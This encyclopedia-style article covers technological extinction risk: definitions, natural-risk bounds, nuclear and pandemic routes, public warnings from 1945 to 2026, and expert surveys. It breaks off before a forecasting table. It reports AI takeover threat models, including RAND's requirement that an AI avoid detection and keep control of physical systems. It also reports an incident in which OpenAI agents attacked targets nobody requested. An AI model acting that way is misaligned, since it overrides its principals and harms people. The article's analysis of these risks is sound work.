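# Extinction risk from technology: how far it is recognised, and why the response is disputed

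## Extinction risk from technology and what it means to recognise it

Extinction risk from technology is the probability that an existing or future technology kills every human being by a stated date, such as 2100. Nuclear weapons made this a serious scientific concern after 1945, and engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) have since become concerns too. The subject covers how far scientists, governments and the public accept that technology could end humanity. It also covers whether to hold the dangerous technologies back, put the whole world under one authority able to control them, or do neither.

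### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

The definition needs to state a time period. As the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. Without a time limit, the probability of extinction is therefore 100%, whereas people fear extinction that comes early.

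Existential risk is a wider class than extinction risk. The standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) divides the outcomes into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

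A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. Nobody has fixed how large the share must be. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, ruled out an event with 10,000 deaths and ruled in one with 10 million on its web page *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and saw no need to draw the line more exactly. (Ten million deaths is about one person in 800 today, so that usage is a generous one.)

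Three cases show where the terms part company.

| Case | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Global catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war that leaves survivors | No | Only if civilisation never recovers | Yes, if it can recover |
| A pandemic that kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No, since nobody is left to recover |
| A permanent global dictatorship | No | Yes, if it really is permanent | No, since it need not kill anyone |

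Whether a nuclear war that leaves survivors counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what they manage to do afterwards. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who calls such a war existential needs to explain why rebuilding would fail. Greaves describes failure as a much smaller population living at subsistence level and never regaining advanced technology. How much this matters depends on one's view about value. Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because if the last 1% die, there will be no later generations. Greaves notes that this conclusion follows easily if one adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and much less easily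 on theories that count only effects on particular people.

A pandemic could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calculates in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that a pathogen with 99.99% lethality would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. AI, unlike a pandemic, also raises the question of what might succeed humanity. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species. If machines killed every human and then built a civilisation of conscious, flourishing minds, that would be extinction, but on Greaves's account it need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classes human extinction as existential by assuming that humanity's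 prospects would vanish along with the humans.

The word "permanent" causes trouble in the dictatorship case, because people living shortly after the takeover could not know whether the regime would last for ever or fall in two centuries. If only the actual outcome counts, nobody could say at the time whether an existential catastrophe had happened. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on how much value one should expect to lose, given the available evidence.

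Not everyone uses the words this way. In a 2022 law, now in the U.S. Code, Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction, which leaves out the dictatorship. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes a similarly narrow definition, after finding that prominent writers on AI use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, which starts at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. So a figure for "existential" or "catastrophic" risk is a figure for extinction only if whoever produced it asked about extinction.

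### Why attention falls on technology and not on nature

Asteroids and volcanoes could also kill everyone, but humanity has been exposed to them for much longer than to dangerous technology. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival over that time to set an upper limit on all natural risks combined, including ones nobody has thought of.

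The model assumes a constant extinction rate, μ, per year, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If μ were 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−13.8), or about one in a million, so rates above this limit are very hard to believe. A looser standard, which rejects rates that give the record less than a one in ten chance, lowers the upper limit to 1 in 87,000 per year. Applying that standard to the genus *Homo*, which originated two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

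To turn an annual rate into a rate per century, take the chance of surviving one year, multiply it by itself a hundred times, and subtract the result from one:

- 1 − (1 − 1/14,000)^100 ≈ 0.71%, or about 1 in 140 per century
- 1 − (1 − 1/87,000)^100 ≈ 0.11%, or about 1 in 870 per century
- 1 − (1 − 1/870,000)^100 ≈ 0.011%, or about 1 in 8,700 per century

These are ceilings, and the true natural risk could be far below any of them. (With rates this small, simply multiplying by 100 gives nearly the same answer.)

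Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how far survivorship bias weakens the evidence from humanity's long record, and found the effect small under most assumptions. The bias arises because only a species that has survived can study its own past. If the extinction rate were high, the few lineages that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, and their histories would be shorter than ours. In the study's simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the strictest upper limit on the extinction rate by a factor of about 1.2 at most. The bias becomes severe only if science almost has to take around 200,000 years to develop, with practically no chance of coming early, which the researchers consider implausible. The geological record is also consistent with a low extinction rate, since asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once in six million years.

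The ceiling covers only hazards that have stayed constant or shrunk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports Seth Baum's argument that it ignores how an old hazard might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. That is a fair point, though it doesn't make much more of the risk natural. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for a natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the natural danger at least fourteenfold. Most of the risk would then be human-made.

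No comparable record exists for technology. At the looser standard, the same method applied to the 81 years since 1945 excludes only extinction rates above about 2.8% per year, and a rate at that limit would mean a 94% chance of extinction within a century. Nobody proposes a figure that high for nuclear weapons, but it shows how little 81 years of survival can prove. To suggest that technological risk exceeds natural risk, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times their strictest ceiling on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a supposition, and they say that this part of their case is speculative. The high estimate of technological risk is therefore a matter of judgement,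 unlike the well-supported low ceiling on natural risk.

### How technology could kill everyone

Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight for years, causing harvests to fail worldwide and starving people who survived the explosions. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team's estimate of over 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, and another team's prediction of less soot and milder effects. Neither outcome is extinction, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause directly. Vermeer reaches the same view even for a case in which AI launches all of the roughly 12,000 warheads.

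Someone could release several engineered pathogens that together kill nearly everyone they infect and that spread before communities can isolate themselves. Vermeer's team judged this a plausible route to extinction, with isolated communities as the main obstacle. A newer concern is mirror bacteria, hypothetical synthetic organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards creating them, arguing that they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

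**Artificial intelligence.** A system far better than people at planning and acting could pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, and nobody would be able to stop it. Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, but became less sure of it. They concluded that causing extinction would be very hard for an AI but not impossible, and that the AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to get human help and avoid detection, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed.

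Two parts of that analysis are open to dispute. The first requirement is stronger than the usual argument about AI requires. As ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe that argument, a system indifferent to people might transform the Earth's environment for some other purpose and kill them as a side effect. The team also examined only nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that nothing would confine an advanced AI to those methods. This objection has force because a list of known hazards can't capture unknown ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival record for that reason, but there is no such record for AI.

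**Nanotechnology.** Machines that copy themselves from ordinary matter could multiply out of control and consume the living things people depend on. This worry is older and has faded somewhat. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, included advanced nanotechnology among the gravest dangers of the century. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention its most ambitious form, atomically precise manufacturing, only briefly, as a theorised technology that nobody has yet developed.

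### The parts of recognition

Recognising extinction risk means accepting that technology could cause extinction. People recognise it to very different degrees, and it helps to distinguish four things. Awareness is having heard of the idea. Estimated probability is how likely a person thinks extinction is by some date. Worry is how much the prospect troubles them. Priority is where they rank it among the issues they want dealt with, and pollsters measure it separately from worry.

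Anna is an invented survey respondent, a 45-year-old teacher who has read several articles about AI and extinction, so her awareness is high. When a pollster asks her to estimate the risk, she says 10% by 2100, which is high by almost any standard for a risk of this kind. Yet she hardly ever worries about it, and she ranks it ninth on a list of ten national issues, well below rents and hospital waiting times.

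Anna's answers are consistent. Spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, her 10% comes to about 1 in 700 a year, while the rent is due every month. She may also doubt that any government could do much about the risk. If she came to believe that a treaty would work, she might rank the risk much higher without changing her probability. The mismatch can also go the other way, since a man who first hears of the idea from the pollster can still name a percentage by guessing for a few seconds. We can therefore infer little from a high number on one poll measure about the others.

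### Agreement about what?

Agreement on extinction risk can likewise mean agreeing that the risk exists, roughly how large it is, or what to do about it. Vermeer accepts that the risk from AI exists, writing that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. He doubts that numerical forecasts of the risk are much use to policymakers, and he rejects shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The Existential Risk Observatory agrees that the possibility is real but disputes his assessment of its size and his advice against a pause.

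Specialists who take the danger seriously can still disagree about how to respond. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) notes that researchers have warned of extreme risks from AI but have not reached a consensus on how to manage them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a concern that stakes this high could be used to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian government, so someone who thinks the risk is high might still fear the measures taken to reduce it.

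Restriction, one of the two main responses in dispute, means deliberately slowing, pausing or forbidding the development of a technology. A moratorium is a restriction that ends at a set time or once a stated condition is met.

Global unification means bringing all states under one authority whose decisions bind them. That authority would be a world government, with the power to make and enforce laws for states.

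Restricting a technology and creating a world authority can be combined, since the authority could forbid the technology everywhere. Each can also exist without the other. Sovereign states can restrict a technology by treaty, and a world authority could decide to build it.

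## Public warnings by scientists and technologists since 1945

The scientists who built the atomic bomb were the first to campaign against its danger, initially in private. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard collected 70 signatures inside the Manhattan Project for a petition that warned President Truman of "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". After Hiroshima his colleagues founded a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in 1946 Albert Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money to explain the bomb to the public. The committee said that a war with atomic bombs would destroy civilisation, and that the only solution was international control of atomic energy and, ultimately, an end to war.

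The campaigners agreed on the danger much more than on the remedy. Einstein wanted a world government. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin*, drafted a statement for the Chicago scientists arguing that a world government could not come before the arms race turned dangerous, so international controls were the urgent task. (Washington's own plan for such controls, the Baruch Plan, failed at the United Nations.)

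Earlier warnings were about civilisation, and the warning of human extinction came with the hydrogen bomb. In March 1954 fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles away. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell then wrote what became the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, published in London in July 1955 with 11 signers, nine of them Nobel laureates. Russell wanted signers from both sides of the Cold War, and he got the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld. The manifesto warned that a war with H-bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". It said a ban on nuclear weapons would help but would not be enough, because any country at war would start making the bombs again. It therefore asked governments to give up war itself.

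### Nuclear winter and its reception

In *Science* in December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated what smoke from burning cities would do to the climate. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. An attack of only 100 megatons on cities could also cause severe cooling, because cities contain so much fuel. A companion paper by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 co-authors concluded that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded". In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan proposed cutting arsenals below the level that could set off a nuclear winter.

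In October, before the papers appeared, Sagan described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Three weeks later about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and Sagan explained nuclear winter in the studio debate that followed. Some scientists complained that he had gone to the public first. In 1986 the climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder cooling from a more realistic model and judged the apocalyptic outcome extremely unlikely. The extinction claim had lost much of its support within three years, though the case for mass starvation still stood.

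### From single weapons to a research field

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* put nuclear war, engineered pathogens, nanotechnology and AI into one class. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged researchers to give up work in some of these areas. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. People often misquote this as the odds of human extinction, but civilisation could collapse and leave survivors. Rees urged caution with high-risk experiments but doubted that anyone could enforce a worldwide ban on a line of research.

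Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and Rees co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In 2014, Max Tegmark and others started the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that funded research and campaigned. Its first open letter on AI, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk supported, appeared in January 2015. The letter called for research into avoiding AI's pitfalls, but not for limits on development.

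### Artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and warned of propaganda, lost jobs, human obsolescence and a loss of control over society. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

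Two months later, all three signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. IT Brew (2023) counted more than 350 signers at launch. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, signed, but the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had. In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the moment with the debates nuclear scientists held before the bomb existed.

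In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained in a letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns publicly. They asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, The Hill reported.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for far more than a six-month pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. These two conditions make it a moratorium, although Russell, who signed, denied that it was one "in the usual sense". Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton signed it (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), as did the Republican strategist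 Steve Bannon. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. The total on the statement's web page later reached 71,390, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

The following month, OpenAI itself warned that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. The company recommended shared safety standards and public oversight.

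### The warnings of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They feared that companies would soon automate AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing that growth. The Next Web reported 1,134 signers on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

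Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI was now speeding up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that worse would follow as AI grew more powerful.

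Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and he still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

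In September 2026, NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit with a warning that AI could kill all humans. His was the best-known resignation of that autumn. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits it with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. Hinton had similarly left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger.

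On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence "is arriving". He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's then-unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Meta had stood apart in 2023, so this was a real change. But Wang asked only that the industry depart from its "default path". The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that Wang had not called for Meta to slow down or for government to step in. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang replied a day after his post that leaders of other laboratories had said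 much the same before him, and pointed to Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model.

That month Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already taken up the warning in September, when they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

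### Chinese voices

Chinese scientists have joined these warnings since 2023. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University signed the one-sentence statement. In 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, signed joint statements with Hinton and Bengio at meetings in Beijing and Venice.

Zeng's position is close to that of the Western scientists. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a commentator from the *People's Daily*, he argued that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could be catastrophic. He doubted that today's main training method, in which people rate a model's answers, would work on such a system. He preferred slowing down a little to risking an irreversible outcome, and wanted an effective international institution to coordinate AI safety.

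In April 2026 Zeng spoke on Capitol Hill with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Tegmark and the Montreal researcher David Krueger, at a public meeting that Sanders chaired. An account by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), records that all four considered loss of control plausible and governments' response insufficient. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety and risk monitoring. Xue's own institute published this account, and four invited speakers can't represent either country's scientists, but the meeting does show that the warning is not purely Western.

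Agreement gets harder once a remedy affects the balance between the two countries. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants restrictions on advanced chips for China to continue during any slowdown. The state-run *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

### Does naming a remedy cost signatures?

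| Warning | Who signed or wrote it | Danger | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1946) | Einstein, Szilard and other scientists | Destruction of civilisation | International control of atomic energy, then an end to war |
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto (1955) | 11 scholars | Possible end of the human race | Governments give up war |
| Nuclear winter papers (1983) | 5 and 20 authors | Severe cold and famine, with extinction possible | Deep arms cuts (Sagan's separate article) |
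| *Our Final Century* (2003) | Rees | Even odds that civilisation fails by 2100 | Caution with high-risk experiments |
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) | Over 30,000, without the heads of the three leading laboratories | Lost jobs, propaganda, loss of control | A pause of at least six months |
| *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) | Over 350 at launch, with those three heads | Extinction | "Global priority", no measure |
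| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | 71,390, from Hinton to Bannon | Harms from economic obsolescence to extinction | Prohibition until two conditions hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | 1,324 employees of AI companies | AI progress beyond human control | US support for developing tools to slow AI |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) | Amodei | Self-improving AI, uncontrolled agents | Slower progress, in three steps |
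| Wang's post (November 2026) | Wang | Loss of human control | A change from the "default path", no measure |

Judging by the signature lists, statements naming only a danger drew wider support from the companies than statements naming a remedy, but not from the rest of society. Wider support would seem natural in both groups, because people who share a fear may still disagree about what to do.

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, displays 50 of its signers, 20 of whom worked for companies that develop AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names about 25 signers of the 2025 statement, none of them from a leading AI company. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement but not the 2025 one. The 2025 signers span a wider political range than the 2023 signers, and include Bannon, Susan Rice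 (Barack Obama's national security adviser), evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety described the 2025 group as a "bipartisan coalition".

The numbers of signatures on the 2023 and 2025 statements can't be usefully compared, because anyone could add a name to the 2025 statement online, whereas the organisers in 2023 confirmed each signer by email or personal contact.

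The two texts of spring 2023, published two months apart, make a better comparison. Fortune (2023) observed that the May statement dropped the "contentious pause business" and gained several prominent people who had not signed the March letter. Altman had criticised that letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. This suggests that the call for a pause kept him from signing, although a different organisation ran the May statement and opinion was changing quickly.

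*Pacing the Frontier*, which the companies endorsed, did make a request, but only for the means to slow down later. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. He also notes that the text did not state the full nature of the existential threat, and thinks this careful wording attracted more signers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the letter too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

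It is also weak evidence of broad support, because only employees of AI companies could sign it and most didn't. According to a count made on the day of publication and reproduced by thezvi, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and are rough.

The letter counts against the simple form of the claim, since its request for action didn't drive the companies away. Whether they sign seems to depend on how much a request would disrupt their business. The pause proposed in 2023 or the prohibition proposed in 2025 would have stopped their main work. Developing tools barely disrupts that work for now, and if governments later applied the tools to every company, none would fall behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) similarly reports that the companies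 increasingly accept that a slowdown may be necessary, but that each would lose too much by slowing down alone.

Amodei's essay is a harder case, because he asked for slower progress now and his rivals still welcomed it. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly treats neither reply as an endorsement of the whole plan. The limits on progress also still depended on everyone else accepting them. The Hugging Face incident had changed the evidence since 2025, so the companies may have become more worried. There are too few declarations to separate that explanation from the one about cost.

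### What company leaders gain from warning

Critics have long suspected company leaders of promoting their products by calling them dangerous, or of inviting rules that would burden smaller competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the AI race when his company was winning it and was preparing to sell shares to the public while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. A speed limit on all companies could protect the leader. Amodei himself presents it as an advantage that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the companies' commercial position. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's safety work also made its models more reliable and so more attractive to large businesses. Quartz described an earlier essay by Amodei as partly a "positioning statement".

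Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before the company existed. The claim about revenue is hard to check from outside. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Embedded evaluators are better evidence of good faith than another essay, because outsiders with access like an employee's could embarrass the company.

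A stronger reply is that the warning doesn't depend on company leaders. Bostrom made it in 2002, before OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic existed, and Bengio and Russell make it from universities. Some people have given up money to make it. Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, according to NDTV. That is evidence that he believes the warning and isn't hyping it for profit, though it doesn't show that he is right.

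Karpf mainly asks whether the industry should regulate itself, a question that remains even if every executive is sincere. Amodei could be right about the danger and still be the wrong person to decide how fast AI should advance, because his company has a financial stake in the pace.

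## How likely experts think extinction is

Most people who have warned about extinction did not say how likely it was. Researchers began collecting experts' estimates in 2008, and the estimates vary widely depending on which experts are asked and the exact question. AI researchers who publish at leading conferences typically say 5% or 10%. People with a record of accurate forecasting give much lower figures, and a few prominent scientists say roughly zero.

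### The first surveys

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks estimated, in an informal questionnaire, how likely various causes were to kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) gives the median answers.

| Cause | Median estimate of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
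| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| All wars | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |
| Any cause | 19% |

Participants at a conference on global catastrophe rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as equally likely to cause extinction, and more likely than any other risk, although worry about nanotechnology has since faded. They thought an engineered pandemic was 40 times as likely to cause extinction as a natural one. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the figures with caution. One reason is that people who attend such a conference have usually already decided that the subject is serious.

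Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) shows how much estimates depend on who is asked. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups how human-level AI would turn out for humanity in the long run. The average probability of an existential catastrophe was 24% among people at a conference on general AI, 18% at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the most-cited AI authors, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association.

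### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tries to survey ordinary AI researchers by inviting everyone who recently published at leading venues, whatever their views. Katja Grace has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*.

| Answers collected | Venues | Replies | Response rate | Median for the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
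| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 10% |

In 2016 the researchers divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked directly for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The last three rows of the table refer to this question, which has no deadline. It covers existential risk and not only extinction, because a world in which people survive but permanently lose control would count.

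In 2023 AI Impacts tested two variations on different groups of respondents.

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 100-year limit hardly lowered the answers, so the respondents seem to expect most of the danger within a century. The answers were higher when the question specified loss of control, which is illogical because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question, but naming a cause apparently makes a disaster easier to imagine. This effect is larger than some of the changes between years.

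AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio, a Hungarian business newspaper, reports 19,874 invitations in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. With the three versions combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues used to find respondents.

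Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of these researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to defer to. He is right that the researchers don't agree on a number, but half of them gave at least 10%, so they also don't agree that the danger is negligible.

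### How one set of answers makes several headlines

Suppose ten researchers estimate the probability of extinction from AI, and their answers, in order, are:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 40%, 90%

The median is 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The answers add up to 164, so the mean is 16.4%. The two highest answers account for 130 of those 164 points. If the most worried researcher had said 50% instead of 90%, the mean would have fallen to 12.4%, while the median would still have been 5%.

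*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk of human extinction or disempowerment from AI at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, put it at 10% or more. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these figures. The Washington Examiner's headline, *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), used the median and left out disempowerment, which made the finding sound narrower and grimmer than it was.

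The example also helps explain why the median appeared to double between 2023 and 2024. If the two researchers who said 5% both move to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises only from 16.4% to 17.4%. People tend to choose round numbers rather than 7% or 8%, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. In the actual surveys, the mean rose by about two points.

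Whether the median or the mean is the better summary depends on its purpose. The median describes the typical respondent and is not affected by how extreme the other answers are. The mean is more useful to someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and wants to combine their estimates, but a handful of 90% answers can dominate it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

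The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, wanted to know whether experts would still disagree after months of argument. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The experts worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the procedure and results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023):

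1. Each participant made forecasts alone and wrote down the reasons.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that both kinds argued with each other and could revise their forecasts.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and everyone made final forecasts.

Paying people for accurate predictions of extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. The organisers therefore rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. On the distant questions, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting the others' answers. They also offered money for persuasive explanations.

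The final medians for extinction by 2100 were as follows. For single causes, the expert column covers only specialists in that field.

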